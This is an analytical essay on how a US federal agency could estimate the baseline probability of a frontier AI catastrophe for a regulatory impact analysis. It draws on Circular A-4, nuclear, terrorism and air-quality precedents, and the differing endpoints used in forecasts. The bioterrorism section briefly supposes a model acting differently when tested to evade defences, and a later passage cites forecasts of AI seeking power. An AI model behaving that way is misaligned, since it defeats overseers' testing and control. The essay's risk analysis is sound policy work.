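# Estimating the Baseline Probability of a Frontier AI Catastrophe for a Federal Regulatory Impact Analysis

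## What is a no-rule baseline, and why does it need a probability?

In a regulatory impact analysis (RIA), a US federal agency sets out the benefits and costs it expects from a major rule. The agency estimates them by comparing the world it expects with the rule to the world it expects without it. The world without the rule is the no-rule baseline, and every benefit is an improvement on it.

For most rules, the baseline starts from a count. An agency that regulates a type of machine can look up how many workers the machines injured last year, project that number forward, and estimate how many of those injuries the rule would prevent. For a rule meant to prevent catastrophes from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), there is no such count. Nobody is known to have used one of these models to start an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, and no model has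 done comparable harm by acting against its operators' intentions. The agency cannot conclude from this record that the risk is zero, and it cannot derive a specific higher number from it either. So instead of a count, the agency has to use an estimate of the probability per year that the catastrophe would happen without the rule.

### Who writes the analysis and who reviews it

The duty to prepare an RIA comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. An agency drafts a significant rule and its analysis, then sends both to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA's staff question the numbers, gather comments from other departments, and can return the draft. After this review, the agency publishes the proposal for public comment, and OIRA later reviews the final version.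 "Economically significant" rules get the fullest analysis. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines these as rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or with material adverse effects on such things as jobs or public health and safety.

The independent regulatory commissions were not subject to this review until February 2025, when Executive Order 14215 extended it to them. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out how these "historically independent" agencies are to comply. OIRA would therefore review the analysis for a frontier AI rule whether the rule came from the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission.

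A second order from early 2025, Executive Order 14192, adds a budget constraint. For each new regulation, agencies must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal and must offset the new rule's costs (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not change the benefit test. Writing as OIRA's acting administrator, Clark (2025) stated in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* that Executive Order 12866 remains the primary order, and that agencies may regulate only on "a reasoned determination that benefits justify costs".

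The order exempts rules that concern national or homeland security, but Clark's conditions are narrow. The benefit-cost analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For a binding rule, OIRA must also agree that the agency has "good cause" to skip the usual notice and comment. On a plain reading, a frontier AI rule that went through ordinary public comment would not qualify. A rule that did qualify would still need the benefit-cost analysis, and it is hard to see how an agency could show a security benefit without describing the danger that would exist if there were no rule.

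### Which version of Circular A-4 applies

OMB's instructions for writing an RIA are in Circular A-4, issued on September 17, 2003. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers OMB invited to assess a later draft, describes the circular as a durable framework that formalised guidance OMB had already published. OMB proposed a thorough revision in April 2023 and completed it that November. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the final revision raised the default discount rate from the draft's 1.7% to 2.0%, allowed agencies to weight benefits by recipients' income, and kept the recommendations for a global point of view.

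The revision lasted a little over a year before Section 6(b) of Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the 1992 version of the companion circular on discounting. Agencies have followed. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped the 2% rate from its guidance for COBRA, a tool for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air, and removed a link to the 2023 document that specified the rate.

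The reversal changed the guidance on baselines less than one might expect. The 2003 circular defines the baseline as "the best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action". EPA's guidelines use nearly the same words, and EPA (2017) adds that the level of detail in the baseline limits the kinds of analysis an agency can do. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a research centre at George Washington University, compared the 2003 text with the April 2023 draft and found that both encourage a "no-action" baseline and tell agencies to forecast it. Both also list the same considerations: how the market will evolve, what outside factors will change, what other regulations are coming, and how far firms comply with existing ones.

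The 2003 circular allows an agency to assume that the world without the rule will resemble the present if that is a reasonable forecast. It usually is not reasonable for AI, whose capabilities change within months. A no-rule baseline for frontier AI has to describe models that do not exist yet and developers who will have changed their safety practices by then, whether or not anyone requires them to.

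Under the 2003 text, agencies should consider measuring a rule against each reasonable baseline when there is more than one and the choice would significantly affect the results. Clark acknowledges the same uncertainty and notes that agencies have often handled it by running the analysis with multiple baselines. For a rule that implements a new statute, he says the primary baseline is the world before the statute, and the agency may add a post-statute baseline to isolate the parts of the rule it had discretion over. An agency carrying out a future AI law would therefore still have to estimate the risk in a world without that law.

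The reinstated passages on uncertainty are more demanding. For rules with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, the 2003 circular calls for a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainties, with probability distributions where possible. Agencies can use expert judgment, which the circular describes as "a useful way to fill key gaps" in their ability to assess uncertainty. If scientific disagreement or lack of knowledge prevents a defensible distribution, the agency should describe benefits and costs under plausible scenarios and give the evidence and assumptions behind each. An agency therefore has to explain what it knows about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but it does not have to produce a single number.

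Analyses under Executive Order 12866 must again use discount rates of both 3% and 7%, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* confirms. If a rule's costs and benefits are both level from year to year, the rate does not affect which is larger, but it matters when the danger lies mostly in the future. An expected benefit of $2 billion 20 years from now is worth about $1.35 billion today at the 2023 rate of 2%, about $1.11 billion at 3%, and about $520 million at 7%. For rules with important effects on later generations, the 2003 text permits a further calculation at a lower positive rate.

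The geographical scope also narrowed. Under the 2003 text, the analysis focuses on benefits and costs to U.S. citizens and residents, and the agency reports effects abroad separately. If an epidemic killed people in every country, the main benefit figure would count only the American losses.

Agencies have not always met even the basic requirement. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is generally sceptical of regulation, graded the baselines in 72 rules from 2008 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 2.4. Four rules scored zero because the baseline was unclear or absent, and fifteen scored one because the agency had asserted a baseline without supporting analysis or evidence. The grades are old and reflect one organisation's judgments, but about a quarter of the rules received one of the two lowest grades, and many of those rules presumably dealt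 with harms far easier to count than an AI catastrophe.

### From a probability to a benefit

The simplest way to turn a baseline into a benefit is to multiply three quantities:

annual benefit = baseline hazard × loss × fraction of risk removed

The baseline hazard is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens without the rule, given that it has not happened yet. The loss is the monetary value of the harm if it happens. The fraction removed is the share of the hazard that the rule eliminates. The result is an expected value, an average over many possible futures. In most years the rule would prevent nothing, because no catastrophe would have happened without it.

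Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1 trillion and the rule would remove 20% of the risk. At roughly $13 million per death prevented, close to the figure the Department of Transportation has used, the loss equals about 77,000 deaths. If the baseline hazard is 0.1% a year, the rule's benefit is 0.001 × $1 trillion × 0.2, or $200 million a year, and if the hazard is 1% a year, the benefit is $2 billion a year.

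The rule, its effectiveness and the loss are the same in both cases. If the rule costs $500 million a year, it has a net cost of $300 million a year under the lower baseline and a net benefit of $1.5 billion a year under the higher one. The higher baseline would also put the rule over the $1 billion threshold at which the 2003 circular calls for formal uncertainty analysis, so the choice of baseline partly determines how thoroughly the agency must defend the rule.

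The formula is a simplification. Catastrophes vary in size, so a careful analysis would replace the single loss with a distribution. The hazard will also probably change from year to year as models improve. Finally, the formula treats a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion, which people who are averse to very large losses would dispute. Refining the formula to address these problems would still require a hazard, and in most cases more information about it.

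### Why break-even analysis does not avoid the problem

When an agency concludes that it cannot estimate a rule's benefits, the 2003 circular recommends a "threshold" or break-even analysis if the unquantified effects are likely to be important. The agency uses the rule's cost to calculate how small the benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism, where the probability of an attack is similarly hard to know.

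If a rule costs $500 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the rule breaks even when it lowers the annual probability of the catastrophe by 0.0005 ($500 million ÷ $1 trillion), or 0.05 percentage points. This method is attractive because the calculation doesn't require a forecast of AI risk.

But analysts still have to judge whether a reduction of 0.05 percentage points is plausible, and that depends on the baseline risk. If the baseline is below 0.05% a year, even a rule that eliminated all of the risk would not cover its cost. The table shows how effective the rule would have to be at different baselines.

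| Baseline hazard per year | Annual benefit if the rule removes 20% of the risk | Share of the risk the rule must remove to cover $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $20 million | Impossible |
| 0.05% | $100 million | 100% |
| 0.1% | $200 million | 50% |
| 0.25% | $500 million | 20% |
| 1% | $2 billion | 5% |

A rough idea of the baseline is sometimes enough. If every defensible estimate were at least 1% a year, the rule would have to remove no more than a twentieth of the risk to break even, and a dispute over whether the true figure was 1% or 3% would not change the conclusion. If defensible estimates ran from 0.01% to 1%, the same calculation would not show whether the rule was justified. At the low end, its costs would exceed its benefits even if it eliminated the risk, while at the high end it would be easy to justify. The width of the range and its position relative to the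 break-even point therefore matter more than the precision of any one estimate.

The break-even point also depends on the size of the loss. At a loss of $10 trillion, the required reduction falls to 0.005 percentage points. Larger catastrophes are normally less likely, so an agency that raises the loss has to estimate the hazard again for the larger event instead of reusing a probability that experts gave for a smaller one. Otherwise, it could make almost any rule pass by choosing a large enough catastrophe.

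### Where federal policy stands

As of early October 2026, the United States appears to have no binding federal safety rule for frontier AI. It came closest in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of the largest models to report regularly on their training runs and safety tests. The proposal would not have set a limit on the risk. It carried out an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the bureau appears never to have finalized the proposal.

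Existing federal oversight is mostly voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, agreed in August 2024 to let a Commerce Department institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. Some states have passed binding laws. These laws and the voluntary practices both belong in the baseline because they would continue without a new federal rule. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of advanced systems take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

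An RIA written now would also call its subject "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that requires executive agencies to make this change. The order covers reports and policy documents but does not require changes to earlier regulations, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose legislative language for it.

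The change could cause an error in a baseline. Forecasters generally use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than humans across most fields. In federal usage, the term now includes an ordinary spam filter if the statutory definition of AI does. An agency that applied a forecast about superintelligence in the forecasters' sense to everything the federal term covers would be estimating the probability of the wrong event.

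## How have agencies estimated disasters with little or no record?

Other agencies have had to regulate disasters that had rarely or never happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the chance of a meltdown at reactors that have run for decades without one, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) writes rules against attacks that nobody has attempted. Agencies have taken their baseline numbers from very different sources, and in some cases have not estimated a probability at all.

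### Reactor accidents

NRC uses probabilistic risk assessment, which works out how often a large accident should happen from how often the smaller failures behind it happen. Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as an earthquake that cuts off outside electricity, and draw an event tree of what could follow. At each branch something works or fails: the backup generators start or they don't, an operator opens a valve in time or doesn't. For a complicated system such as the generators, a separate fault tree derives the chance of failure from the failure rates of the parts. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along one path gives the frequency of that accident, and the total risk is a sum over all the paths:

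risk = Σ (frequency of accident *i* × consequences of accident *i*)

Analysts can estimate the probability of an accident they have never seen if they have seen the parts involved fail often enough to measure the failure rates.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, NRC's staff asked whether US boiling-water reactors with similar containment structures should have vents that still work once the core has begun to melt, and whether those vents should have filters to trap radioactive material. The 2012 calculation in NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* used a baseline core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one accident in 50,000 years of running a reactor. The staff took this figure from NRC's own plant models and attributed 80% of it to external hazards.

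The staff then estimated what would happen after core damage began. From historical data, they estimated a 38% chance that outside power, if still out at that point, would not return before the molten core broke through the reactor vessel. Using a standard method for estimating human error, they estimated a 30% chance that operators would fail to open a manual vent when they had plenty of time. For a vent that opens by itself under pressure, they used a failure probability of 0.1%, citing "engineering judgment." The overall method, which NRC has used since the 1970s, therefore still relies on judgment where data are lacking.

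The table shows the estimated net benefit per reactor.

| Assumptions | Vent without filter | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year | −$1.25 million | −$14.8 million |
| Ten times that frequency | +$5.7 million | −$2.7 million |
| Ten times that frequency, and twice the value per unit of radiation dose avoided | +$7.4 million | +$0.35 million |

The staff were quite uncertain about the baseline, so they gave it a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile was ten times its median. This implies a 90% range from about 0.75 to 75 accidents per million reactor-years. The tenfold increase in the table is at roughly the 99th percentile of that distribution. The filters' benefits therefore exceeded their cost only if the true frequency was close to the highest the staff considered possible and NRC also doubled the value it placed on avoiding radiation. The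 staff recommended the filters anyway, on qualitative grounds such as having several independent barriers. The commissioners approved the vents without filters and asked for more analysis.

That analysis lowered the baseline. The 2012 study had taken a generic core damage frequency from earlier assessments, as Satorius explained to the commissioners in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015). The new study modelled how an earthquake or internal fault could lead to a long loss of power and then to core damage, and it arrived at a lower frequency. It also counted the vents NRC had ordered in 2013 as part of the baseline, which left less risk for a filter to remove. The staff dropped the filter requirement. In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 against seeking public comment on it, according to a critical press release from Markey's office (2015).

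An event tree lets critics dispute a single branch, which the agency can then replace before recalculating. Frontier AI has no components with long failure records like those of pumps and valves. Developers can test a model's safeguards, but they replace the model within months, and the people trying to defeat the safeguards learn from each attempt. An analyst could still draw an event tree for an AI catastrophe, and records of partial failures might inform a few branches, but experts would have to estimate most of the probabilities.

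A second limitation is that NRC excluded accidents caused by sabotage or terrorism from the 2015 study, as Satorius notes. Misuse is that kind of event, and it is one of the main ways frontier AI might cause a catastrophe.

### Border security and cyber incidents

DHS could not exclude deliberate attacks, since preventing them was the purpose of its rules. In 2008, DHS and the State Department issued a rule requiring travellers entering the United States by land or sea from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere to carry a passport or another approved document. The departments estimated the cost at $3.3 billion over 2005–2018, using a 3% discount rate. They said they could not readily quantify the security benefits with traditional methods, so they used break-even analysis.

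Willis and LaTourrette (2008), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, applied that method to the land portion of the same rule. They took the expected annual loss from a commercial model built by Risk Management Solutions, a firm that serves insurers. The loss was $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued casualties, and the rule had to reduce it by 7% to 13% to break even. If the true loss were half as large, the required percentage reduction would double.

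The terrorism baseline came from a private model whose attack frequencies depend heavily on expert judgement. RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, the working paper behind the article, describes the available data and methods as inadequate for a full benefit-cost analysis of terrorism rules. An agency could likewise take a frontier AI baseline from an insurer's model, if a credible one existed, but it would have to defend assumptions it might not be allowed to publish.

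The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, faced an easier version of the problem in 2024, when it proposed requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) estimates the combined cost to industry and government at about $245 million a year. It describes the benefits qualitatively, then uses break-even analysis.

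CISA noted that DHS had previously used break-even analysis for terrorist attacks and other extremely rare events, whereas the reporting rule concerned incidents that are far more common and have become more frequent since 2018. CISA could therefore include a table of past cyber events and their losses, compiled from a 2022 industry study. An agency could compile a similar table for ordinary AI-assisted fraud or hacking, but it could not use those counts as the baseline for an attack that disabled a large part of the power grid. The frequency of common incidents is little help in estimating the frequency of the largest ones unless the agency also knows how quickly frequency falls as severity rises.

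CISA, quoting the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, calls the result of a break-even analysis a "conditional justification." The analysis identifies the assumptions under which a rule would be worthwhile but does not establish that they are true.

### Bioterrorism

DHS once tried to estimate attack probabilities directly. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats, and in 2006 DHS completed a computer-based Biological Threat Risk Assessment covering the deliberate release of 28 agents. The assessment was meant to guide biodefence spending, not to support a particular rule. It comes closest among the federal precedents to what an agency would need for AI misuse.

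For its bioterrorism risk assessment, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adapted the event tree used by nuclear engineers. A diagram in the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* shows that the tree starts with how often a group initiates an attack, then follows the group's choice of target and agent, production, release, detection and medical response. DHS had little data for many of these steps, so it asked subject-matter experts for the probabilities.

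In 2008 a National Research Council committee, which DHS had asked to review the method, recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The committee's main objection was that the assessment gave terrorists' decisions fixed probabilities, as if they were random events. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists observe defences and look for weaknesses. The committee therefore argued that the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

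Suppose experts say that 30% of biological attacks would use anthrax. If the government then stockpiles enough vaccine to make anthrax useless as a weapon, a probability tree with fixed probabilities would show a 30% fall in successful attacks. But attackers who learned of the stockpile might switch to another agent, and the actual fall could be close to zero. An agency could make the same error in an AI baseline by assuming a fixed probability that attackers would use one developer's model, regardless of which models have the weakest safeguards.

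The committee proposed modelling the attackers' decisions explicitly, for example with game theory. This would allow for switching, but the analyst would have to specify the attackers' goals, resources and knowledge, and much of that would also have to come from experts. Modelling adversaries is also harder for AI than it was for bioterrorism in 2006. One concern is that frontier models could enable attacks by people who currently lack the skill, so the set of adversaries depends on the technology. In loss-of-control scenarios, the model itself might respond to defences, for instance by behaving differently when tested, and there is no history of its past attacks to study.

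DHS also reported its results only in "normalized" form, as relative risks with no absolute scale. The National Research Council objected that readers could neither check the results nor tell how large the risks were. Its committee asked only for "some sense of the magnitude" of the probabilities and consequences. One agent could account for 40% of the total risk whether the expected loss is four lives a year or 40,000. That percentage may help a department divide a fixed biodefence budget, but an RIA needs the absolute figure. Many rankings of AI risks have the same limitation.

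Several of the other objections concerned complexity that the evidence could not support. DHS had asked experts for probability distributions over probabilities, although the averages of those distributions would have produced the same answer. Its epidemic model required pathogen data that did not exist. DHS also calculated the consequences of repeated attacks without changing the rest of the model after the first. The committee thought this calculation was mathematically wrong and that, in any case, every assumption would have to change after a first attack.

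DHS promised on its website to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", but it did not simply accept the verdict. The attachments to its technical review of the report include a summary of a poll of risk and decision analysts, a May 2008 letter to the president of the National Academies about the committee's key recommendation, and a file on "alleged" mathematical errors. Specialists still disagree about whether experts can usefully assign probabilities to attackers' choices. The objection to reporting only relative risks is much harder to answer, at least for benefit-cost analysis.

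### Fine particles and deaths

In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, in its RIA for a rule tightening the national air quality standard for fine particles. Most of the rule's estimated benefit came from preventing early deaths, so the result depended on how many deaths a given reduction in pollution would prevent. In individual interviews for EPA, twelve experts each gave a probability distribution for the percentage fall in annual adult deaths if the average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre.

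EPA calculated the rule's benefits separately for each expert instead of merging their answers into one distribution, and reported the results beside estimates taken directly from epidemiological studies. The experts' results ranged from about $9 billion to more than $70 billion a year in 2020, against costs of roughly $5 billion. Despite this roughly eightfold range, the benefits exceeded the costs on every expert's central estimate.

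This is the best precedent for the procedure, because an agency put quantified expert judgement into an RIA and reported the experts' disagreement. It is a weaker precedent for the kind of quantity an AI baseline needs, because the experts had a large body of evidence to interpret. Monitors measure particle concentrations every day, death records are nearly complete, and researchers had followed hundreds of thousands of people in cities with different levels of pollution. The open questions were how steeply deaths rose with pollution and how much of that relationship was causal.

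Frontier AI has no measured dose in this sense. No study relates a model's score on a test of virology knowledge to a number of epidemics, so the score can't be used the way a particle concentration is. Experts on AI catastrophe have to judge whether an unprecedented event will happen, as well as how strongly one measured quantity affects another.

### What a federal assessment of catastrophic risk said about AI

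Congress has asked for something closer to an AI baseline. In December 2022, it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act required DHS to assess threats to human civilisation over the following 30 years and, where feasible and credible, to estimate each threat's likelihood and consequences separately. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government, published the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. Henry Willis, who co-wrote the border-rule study, led the team.

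RAND covered asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. For asteroids and volcanoes, it could use a geological record long enough to suggest frequencies. It gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, but it described how AI could disrupt infrastructure, economies and government, or leave humans without meaningful control. It treated AI largely as something that could worsen other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and judged that the risk might grow over the coming decade.

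An agency could cite this assessment as evidence that the federal government takes the danger seriously, but the assessment does not provide a hazard rate. Opponents of a rule could cite it too, because the RAND team had a statutory invitation to estimate the likelihood and did not produce a number. The lack of a number doesn't show that the probability is low. It also doesn't show that nobody could defend a range, since RAND was comparing six very different hazards and did not have to decide whether any particular rule was worth its cost. Still, an agency that published a probability two years later would have to explain what it had learned or done differently.

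If AI amplifies other risks, for example by making pandemics more likely, the relevant baseline is the additional risk from AI. An agency that added a full pandemic estimate to a separate AI estimate would then count some deaths twice.

### Proposals to change the guidance

Before RAND's assessment, *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed changes to federal analysis that would have made such estimates routine. Phillips-Robins observed that no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment had tried to value the regulation of misaligned AI or the prevention of bioterrorism. He suggested amending Circular A-4 so that agencies would quantify catastrophic risks as far as possible and also give a robust qualitative justification. He also proposed an executive order requiring each relevant agency to send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the probability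 and size of the threats it deals with.

Phillips-Robins defends using numbers against economists such as John Kay and Mervyn King, who think it misleading to describe catastrophes like pandemics or nuclear annihilation in terms of probabilities. He replies that policymakers cannot avoid judging the risk, because doing nothing is also a choice, and it assumes that the risk is too small to justify the cost of acting. He rejects the precautionary principle as an alternative because every available policy leaves some chance of disaster, so policymakers cannot choose among policies by trying to avoid the worst outcome.

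The argument shows less than an agency would need. In the earlier example, a rule costs $500 million a year and would remove 20% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. An agency that rejects the rule after comparing only those costs and benefits is acting as if the hazard were below 0.25% a year. That upper bound, implied by the decision, is consistent with a belief of 0.2% or of one in a billion, and gives the agency no evidence for either figure. Phillips-Robins partly concedes this when he warns against relying on the numbers alone. When almost all of a rule's benefit comes from multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous loss, he would treat the size of the result as a reason to suspect the estimate, and would want the agency to have a plausible case that doesn't depend on the multiplication.

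Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, thinks the main obstacle is institutional, because OIRA reviews only the rules that agencies send it, and so nobody analyzes the costs and benefits of a decision not to regulate. He proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide review of catastrophic risks, with public comment, to look for measures worth taking. One of his models is the interagency group that developed the social cost of carbon, a dollar value for the damage from a tonne of emissions, which agencies then used in many rules. A comparable group could produce a shared range for the hazard from frontier AI, which would at least stop agencies from choosing whichever baseline suited their rule.

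The reinstated 2003 circular predates both proposals, and an agency working under it has no guidance specific to AI catastrophes and no shared estimate of their probability. Livermore is right that better methods will not help if no agency works on the problem. But methods are a bigger obstacle for frontier AI than he suggests they are for catastrophic risks in general. A group on AI would first have to agree on which event to estimate, whereas the social cost of carbon group could start from measured emissions and a century of temperature records.

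## Which event should the baseline count?

People who give a probability of "AI catastrophe" are often estimating different events. Even the shorthand "p(doom)" has more than one meaning. The main text of *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses it for human extinction after people lose control of superintelligent AI, while a footnote gives Wikipedia's broader definition, which covers any existentially catastrophic outcome from AI.

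An agency needs to define precisely the event whose probability it will estimate, called the endpoint, because a 3% chance of human extinction would justify very different rules from a 3% chance of a billion-dollar accident.

### What the published probabilities refer to

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters estimated threats to humanity. Hadshar, who summarised the AI questions with the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000 and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or roughly 800 million people today. The tournament's AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3% and catastrophe at 12%, so confusing the two changes the estimate by a factor of four.

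*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, asked AI researchers about a different event: extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which would count even if nobody died. Two of the three versions of the question had no deadline, so an agency cannot work out an annual rate from the answers to those versions.

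*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Delphi survey of AI risks, in which experts gave estimates, saw one another's anonymous reasoning and revised their estimates. The survey's lowest death threshold was still very high, at more than 1 million deaths. Harm also counted as "catastrophic" if it involved more than $100 billion in financial losses or civilisation-scale damage to intangible things such as democratic norms. For biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

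State laws use much lower thresholds. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds in its amended text, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

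| Event | Period | Deaths needed | Dollar loss that also qualifies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | About 8 billion | – | Hadshar |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline, or 100 years | None | – | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | About 800 million | – | Hadshar |
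| An AI risk causes catastrophic harm, which can be intangible | Five years to September 2030 | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion | Saeri and colleagues |
| People cause an epidemic, with or without AI | During 2028 | Over 100,000 | – | Forecasting Research Institute |
| A frontier model materially contributes to a single incident | None | Over 50, counting serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property | California Legislature; New York State Senate |

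Comparisons of forecasts can hide these differences. Hadshar lists the tournament's figures for the death of a tenth of humanity beside Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of about 14% by 2070, which is for AI systems seeking power in unintended ways and causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. At $13 million per death, $1 trillion is equivalent to about 77,000 deaths, roughly one ten-thousandth of the 800 million people who make up a tenth of humanity. Hadshar explains the definitions in footnotes, but an analyst who copied only the percentages into an RIA would be comparing two different disasters.

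The statutory thresholds have the advantage that legislatures chose them, but the casualty and dollar figures were not derived from an estimate of equal harm. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty figure at more than 100, according to the California State Assembly. The RAISE Act as first signed used nearly the same figure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both states later lowered the casualty figure to 50 but left the $1 billion figure unchanged. The thresholds are also too low for a rule justified by catastrophes. A rule costing $500 million a year would have to prevent a $1 billion incident every two years to break even.

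The 2022 act behind the assessment by RAND (2024) concerns incidents that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale", so the event must be very large, but federal law sets no numerical threshold.

### One endpoint with two very different losses

The Delphi study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes at least $100 billion in losses or a million deaths. At about $13 million per death, a million deaths equals $13 trillion, which is 130 times the $100 billion threshold. An agency therefore cannot simply multiply a published probability by a single loss.

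The panel's average five-year probability for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%. The expected five-year loss is about $21 billion if the experts had in mind losses just above $100 billion, and about $2.7 trillion if they had in mind a million deaths. The published average is consistent with both, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

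The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Pilot tests showed that some AI risks already cost more than that each year, so the threshold was raised. The next category down still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fell into neither category.

An endpoint can combine deaths and dollars if the thresholds roughly match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* used 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages for a later question. At $13 million per death, 100,000 deaths are valued at $1.3 trillion, so it matters much less whether a forecaster was thinking about deaths or damages. The state thresholds are also fairly close, since 50 deaths are valued at $650 million, although the laws count a serious injury the same as a death.

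The value per death also has to stay fixed. One version of a report on AI and bioterrorism, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, equates about 10,000 expected deaths a year with $120 billion, or $12 million per death. Another version, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. At that lower value, it takes about 12,000 deaths to reach a $100 billion threshold, compared with 7,700 at about $13 million per death.

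### Putting estimates on one scale

Once deaths and damage are in the same unit, an agency can place estimates on an exceedance curve, which gives the annual probability of a loss above any given size. The curve falls from left to right because every event that kills more than a million people also kills more than 100,000.

If an agency has an estimate at one threshold and needs it at another, it has to assume how steeply the curve falls. A common assumption is a power law:

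H(x) = H(x₀) × (x / x₀)^−α

Here H(x₀) is the annual probability of a loss above the threshold that experts were asked about, H(x) is the probability at the threshold the agency wants, and α is the slope. Raising the threshold tenfold reduces the probability to a tenth if the slope is 1 and to about a third if it is 0.5.

Suppose experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.1% a year.

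| Threshold | Value at $13 million per death | Annual probability, slope 0.5 | Annual probability, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | $130 billion | 0.32% | 1% |
| 100,000 deaths | $1.3 trillion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | 0.032% | 0.01% |

Raising the death threshold tenfold divides the probability by about three on the flatter slope and ten on the steeper one. Going from 100,000 deaths to the tournament's 800 million divides it by about 89 on the flatter slope and 8,000 on the steeper one, so I would not put much weight on a conversion that large.

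The slope also affects the average size of qualifying events. Suppose no event can kill more than the US population of about 340 million. The average event above 100,000 deaths would then kill about 900,000 people on the steeper slope and about 12 million on the flatter one. With the same 0.1% hazard of such an event, the expected loss would be roughly $12 billion a year on the steeper slope and $150 billion on the flatter one. An agency could therefore settle on a hazard at its threshold and still be uncertain about the benefit by a factor of more than ten.

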